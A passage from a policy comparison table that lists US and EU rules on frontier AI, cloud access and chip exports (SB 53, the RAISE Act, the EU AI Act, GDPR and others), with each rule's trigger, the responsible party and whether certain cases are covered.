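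| SB 53, in force | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later tuning | The frontier developer | Not caught, unless the base model is already over the threshold; then arguable | Same |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | The frontier developer | Same as SB 53 | Same |
| US identity checks, proposed in January 2024 | A foreign customer | The American cloud provider | Caught, if a foreign owner rented the chip directly | Same |
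| Remote Access Security Act, passed only by the House | Whatever remote access Commerce chose to regulate | Set by later rules | Not caught by the bill alone | Same |
| Cloud Security Act, in committee | A provider's choice to report a customer | The cloud provider | No duty | No duty |
| Commerce rule on remote access, in force since November 2026 | Over 12 million TPP for companies from restricted countries | The chip supplier or data-centre operator | Not caught alone; may count towards a data centre's total | Same |
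| Nvidia's condition, reported but unconfirmed | More than half of a buyer's chips leased to Chinese firms | The buyer of the chips | Not caught | Not caught |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | A listed purpose, such as hiring | The system's provider and the firm that uses it | Caught, if the purpose is listed | Same |
| EU transparency rules, in force | Direct contact with people, or generated text | Mainly the system's provider | Caught, if the agent writes to people itself | Same |
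| GDPR, in force | Use of personal data | The tuning service, host or firm | Caught, except for purely personal use | Caught only if the tasks or attempts contain personal data |
| Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | A defect that causes injury or other listed damage | The manufacturer, including anyone who substantially modifies the product | Caught, if the agent does such damage | Same |
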